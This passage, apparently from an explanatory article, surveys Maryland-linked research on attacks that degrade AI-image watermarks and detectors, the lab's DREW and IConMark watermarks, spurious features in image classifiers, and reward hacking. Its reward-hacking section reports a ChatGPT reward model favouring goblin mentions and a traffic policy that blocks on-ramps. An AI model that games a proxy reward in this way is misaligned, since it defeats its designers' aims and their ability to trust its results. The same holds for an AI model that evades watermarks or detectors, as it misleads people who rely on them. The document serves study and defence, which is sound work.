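The team tested this on 100 ordinary photographs and their watermarked copies. The AUROC of several faint watermarks fell below 0.65. For watermarks that change the picture more, the theorem gives no useful limit, but a different attack worked on some of them, reducing the AUROC of Tree-Ring, another watermark from Goldstein's group, to 0.14. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated watermarked images as less likely to have a watermark than ordinary ones. StegaStamp was more resistant, and only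 changes large enough that people might notice them reduced its detector to guessing.

A second theorem covers detectors that look for signs of fakery without relying on a watermark. The more random variation such a detector tolerates without changing its answer, the lower its maximum AUROC, and this maximum falls as fakes look more like real photographs. In tests on fake faces, the detectors that tolerated more noise were less accurate.

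Other researchers have since found similar weaknesses, though defences can reduce some of them. *RAID* (2025) reports that seven image detectors generally failed against attacks designed with full knowledge of how they worked, and that high accuracy on unaltered images did not indicate robustness. Many real attackers would not know how a detector works. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) covers this case and reports that a simple defence made four leading detectors significantly more robust to the strongest of five attacks.

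### The lab's own watermarks

Saberi and colleagues called designing a robust image watermark "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task", and the lab later tried two approaches.

*DREW* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2024) traces an altered picture back to its original in a database. An image watermark can hold only about 100 to 200 bits, too few to give every picture in a huge collection its own code and still recover that code after the picture is altered. DREW therefore divides the collection into groups and gives all the pictures in a group the same short code. It adds spare bits so that a program can correct errors in the code.

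DREW reads the code in a submitted picture and looks for the closest match within the group it indicates. If the code is too damaged to be reliable, DREW searches the whole collection, so a broken watermark usually makes the results no worse than an ordinary search's. For some collections and types of edit, this method improved search accuracy by up to 40%. But DREW can only recognise pictures that someone has already stored and marked, and can't tell whether an unfamiliar image came from AI.

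*IConMark* (Sadasivan, Saberi and Feizi, 2025) uses objects in the picture as the watermark. The system keeps a private list of 100 distinctive objects, such as a brass table lamp. When a user asks for an image, a language model picks nine that suit the scene and adds them to the request. To check an image later, a second model looks for each of the 100 objects, and the system counts how many it finds. A person with the list could do the same check by eye.

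On images made from everyday captions, IConMark's AUROC averaged 0.958 across unedited images and four kinds of edit, compared with 0.803 for StegaStamp. On a harder set of captions, the averages were 0.861 and 0.801. StegaStamp was almost perfect on unedited images but did no better than chance after two kinds of edit.

Despite these averages, at a false positive rate of 1%, IConMark caught only 76% of unedited images from the everyday captions and 18% from the harder ones, while StegaStamp caught all of them. Real photographs also contain objects such as lamps and street signs, so a few matches are weak evidence of a watermark. IConMark also adds objects that users didn't ask for. Using both watermarks together worked best, with average AUROCs of 0.981 for the everyday captions and 0.940 for the harder ones.

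Sadasivan had worked on watermarking as an intern at Meta the year before. IConMark lists only Maryland as an affiliation, so it is unclear whether the idea began at Meta.

### Press, policy and advice

The findings got a lot of press attention, some of which went further than the papers did. In October 2023, *Wired* ran a headline saying that researchers had tested AI watermarks "and Broke All of Them", although Saberi and colleagues had left open the possibility of a robust one. In a *Washington Post* article on what the text results meant for teachers, Feizi argued that schools should help students use AI and learn from it rather than police it.

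"You cannot completely rely on these tools, especially for sensitive applications," Sadasivan told the technology site Built In, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Detection*. Sadasivan also lists an invited talk on detecting AI content at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in May 2024 and another talk at the UK AI Safety Institute that November. The talks show official interest, but they are not evidence that either body changed its policy.

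Policy advice from outside the lab has reached similar conclusions. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings Institution guide, Srinivasan (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content in certain contexts. Srinivasan considers watermarks more accurate and harder to remove than the alternatives, but of limited use when the stakes are high, because a determined person can degrade them. Srinivasan sees identifying most of the output of popular models as a realistic aim, since most of their users won't try to hide it, but doubts that even a 1% false positive rate is low enough for education.

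In *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good way…* (December 2025), the statistician Ambuj Tewari similarly argued that institutions can't enforce rules on AI writing with detectors alone. Detectors trained on examples fall behind as new models appear, statistical tests often need access to the model that wrote the text, and watermarks depend on the cooperation of AI companies.

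## Misleading features, unforeseen attacks and reward hacking

A classifier can also fail without an attacker. Most photographs of drakes (male ducks) include water, so a model can do well on drakes in a benchmark by recognising water, and then miss a drake on a lawn. Water is a spurious feature here, while the bird's head is a core feature because it is part of the object.

### Which features a classifier uses

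Earlier methods mostly required people to guess which spurious features a model might be using. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) instead took candidates from inside a network. They started with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that had been adversarially trained (trained on images altered to fool it). Individual neurons near the output of such a network often respond to things people can recognise.

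1. For each class, Singla and Feizi picked the five neurons, out of 2,048, that contributed most on average to the network's score for that class.
2. Five online workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps marking the relevant pixels. They decided by majority whether the neuron was responding to the main object, to a separate object or to the background.
3. Singla and Feizi applied each label to the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most, using the heatmaps to mark the regions. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers in a second survey agreed that the strongest and weakest of these images showed the same thing.

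The resulting dataset covers 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and has 52,521 images. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. All five features were judged spurious for the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt classes.

Singla and Feizi measured how much a model depends on a feature by adding mild noise to the feature's region of the image and recording the drop in accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drake images. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region cut it by at most 4.6. Over the whole dataset, four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

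The method can find only features that a heatmap can mark, so it might miss a model's use of a person's gender. It also examines only five neurons per class. The fourth and fifth neurons were spurious more often than the first three, so examining more neurons would probably reveal more spurious features.

### Training against attacks can make backgrounds matter more

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Several researchers had argued that adversarial examples work because models use these features, which implies that adversarial training should reduce that reliance.

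Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. It has one core feature and one spurious feature, which nearly always has the same value as the core feature. The model can give the core feature a weight of 1 and ignore the spurious one, or give each a weight of ½. Without an attack, both versions predict about equally well.

An attacker who can move the input a Euclidean distance ε can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 for the first version and √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, for the second. Using the spurious feature weakens the attack by 29%, because the attacker has to split the same total distance between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second version, which makes errors when the two features stop matching.

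If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε at once, the shift is ε times the sum of the weights. That sum is 1 for both versions, so the spurious feature gives no protection. It helps only if it has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅙ contributes as much as ½ did before, and the sum falls to ⅔.

Moayeri and colleagues proved the general version for linear models, assuming that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. Real photographs don't separate these features so cleanly, so they also tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks. Half were trained against attacks limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (L2), and half against attacks limited only by the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞).

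| Benchmark | What changes | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Household objects appear in real homes, at unusual angles | Accuracy fell further than the networks' lower ordinary accuracy would explain |
| RIVAL10 | Noise covers the object or the background, with 10 broad classes | Backgrounds mattered more after both types of training |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise covers core or spurious regions, with all 1,000 classes | Spurious regions mattered more after L2 training, but not after L∞ |
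| ImageNet-9 | Objects appear on backgrounds from other classes | 9 of 10 L2 networks and 5 of 10 L∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones |
| Waterbirds | Land birds appear over water, and water birds over land | All 10 L2 networks and 6 of 10 L∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones |

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi built Salient ImageNet-1M, a larger version of Singla's dataset. As a check, Moayeri and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C, which blurs or otherwise degrades whole pictures but leaves objects on their usual backgrounds. The networks did no worse there than their ordinary accuracy would predict, which supports the explanation.

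The neurons in the original Salient ImageNet came from a network trained against L2 attacks, the type with the stronger effect, so spurious features may be more common among them than in an ordinary network. The noise tests are better evidence about ordinary networks because they measured those networks directly.

### Splitting a score into skills

Overall accuracy can hide weaknesses in language models too. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues asked GPT-4o to solve about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and name the skill it used at each step. They then grouped the questions by skill across benchmarks. After merging near-duplicates, they had 332 groups of at least 100 questions each.

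Most of GPT-4o's skill labels were relevant, even on questions it answered wrongly. Three other models rated 94.1% of one sample of labels as relevant, and people rated 95.7% of another sample as relevant.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other. But Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two, on average, at computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Some of the largest gaps may be partly luck, since a score on 100 questions has a margin of error of several points and these gaps are the most extreme from hundreds of comparisons.

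In a second, more convincing test, Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills in the other questions. This raised accuracy by about 3% over using a single model, and by 3.5% to 6.8% on the text-only benchmark MMLU Pro. Newer models have replaced all three, so the method now matters more than the rankings.

### A defence against attacks it has not seen

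Adversarial training usually protects a model only against the kind of attack it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks classified 49.0% of images correctly under such an attack, but only 4.8% when an attacker slightly warped the picture. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to protect models against every change a person wouldn't notice.

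No formula describes what people notice, so they used a learned measure called LPIPS. It passes two images through a neural network, rescales the network's internal activations and takes the straight-line distance between the two sets. In a survey with about 14,000 responses, people judged whether two briefly displayed images were the same. The types of attack that people noticed more often tended to have larger LPIPS distances, with a correlation of 0.94.

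The defence, perceptual adversarial training, repeatedly searches for the most damaging change within a set LPIPS distance and trains the classifier on the result. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks not used in training: L2 and L∞ changes, warping, recolouring and distortions like those of JPEG compression. The best version classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for training against L2 attacks and 0.5% for L∞. On CIFAR-10, another version scored 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for networks trained on the test attacks themselves.

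The broader protection lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures to 72.6%, from 89.1% for an ordinary network. The defence provides no certificate, and an attack designed around LPIPS reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. The defence isn't designed to cover stickers and other visible patches.

### Correlated proxies

A reinforcement-learning system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward. Laidlaw began the April 2025 talk on reward hacking with a boat-racing game in which the boat collects points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing laps.

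Current language models have the problem too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how OpenAI tried to give its models a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned creatures such as goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT began bringing them up constantly.

Reward hacking is easy to recognise but hard to define. A proxy unrelated to the real goal will produce bad results, but that is just a bad proxy, not reward hacking. A policy slightly worse than ideal isn't reward hacking either. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues proposed a definition of an "unhackable" proxy, but found that only the true reward, possibly rescaled, could meet it.

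Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define both a reasonable proxy and a bad result by comparison with a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning:

- A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy encounters.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

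One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a policy trained only on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

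The proxy can be completely wrong about blocked ramps and still count as reasonable, because human drivers almost never block them. But the definition depends heavily on the reference policy. A system that exploits its proxy but does better than a poor reference policy isn't reward hacking by this definition.

#### The bound

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a minimum for how much the true reward improves:

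G ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) × D)).

G is the gain in true reward over the reference policy and P is the gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has drifted from the reference policy's. Each combination of state and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy encounters it divided by how often the reference policy does. D is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

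The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error averages zero under the reference policy, so a new policy can gain from it only by spending more time where the error is positive. The most it can gain this way is √((1 − r²) × D), and any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy gains 0.9 on the proxy with a drift of 1, its true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If it gains 1.0 with a drift of 4, the bound falls to (1.0 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

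This suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty for drift. The method, ORPO, estimates the drift with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The theorem guarantees that the true reward has risen if the bound is above zero, but not that the method will find an improvement.

#### Why the penalty covers states as well as actions

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback already penalise drift from a reference policy, but they usually compare only the actions that the two policies would choose in the same state. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. These small differences add up, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the states visited catches this. Laidlaw and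 colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a general guarantee like theirs.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. They can differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it encounters later.

ORPO also replaces the usual measure of drift, KL divergence, with chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour more heavily. If a new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that takes up 0.1% of the reference policy's time, the chi-squared divergence is about 9.8 and the KL divergence about 0.37. If the situation were ten times rarer under the reference policy, chi-squared would rise to about 100, but KL only to 0.60.

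#### Results

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy in five settings. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
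| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy every time, as the definition of reward hacking requires. The new penalty beat the usual one in all five settings, by a large margin for glucose control and a very small one for the chatbot, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, since a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65.

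These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way or calculate r exactly. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one, so a poor choice does less harm.

Other researchers have begun to use Laidlaw's definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than Skalse's and proves that the paper's method, which uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function, rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw defines it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds directly on the framework, starting from ORPO.

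### AssistanceZero

Assistance games offer another way to deal with a faulty proxy, because the assistant starts out uncertain about the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets one in Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, then searches ahead for helpful actions. In a trial, 16 people each built one house alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's usefulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert, and they needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some participants noticed that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one wrong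 block, it would remove others like it. The imitation-trained assistant was a weak comparison because its human examples came from only nine recorded sessions, and the team didn't compare AssistanceZero with full training on human feedback.

### A resemblance between the two lines of work

Water correlates with drakes in ImageNet, and high average speed correlates with short commutes in normal traffic. Both correlations can fail in other conditions, so Laidlaw's work on reward hacking may seem to continue the Maryland research on spurious features.

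The sources don't support that. The main text of *Correlated Proxies* discusses earlier research on reward hacking and reinforcement learning, but doesn't connect it to spurious features or adversarial examples. In the talk, Laidlaw described reward hacking as going outside the reference policy's distribution, and didn't mention the Maryland work either. Laidlaw also didn't co-write Salient ImageNet or Moayeri's 2022 paper, which cites Laidlaw's work only in passing, among other attacks and defences.

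Reward hacking works more like an adversarial attack, though this too is only a resemblance. A policy in training searches for behaviour that the proxy overrates, much as an attacker searches for an image that a classifier gets wrong, whereas a drake on a lawn is just an unusual photograph.

The case for continuity is stronger between the perceptual defence and the 2026 study of chatbot monitors by Feng and colleagues. Laidlaw co-wrote both papers, and each tests systems on problems left out of their training and uses a network's internal activations to measure distance.
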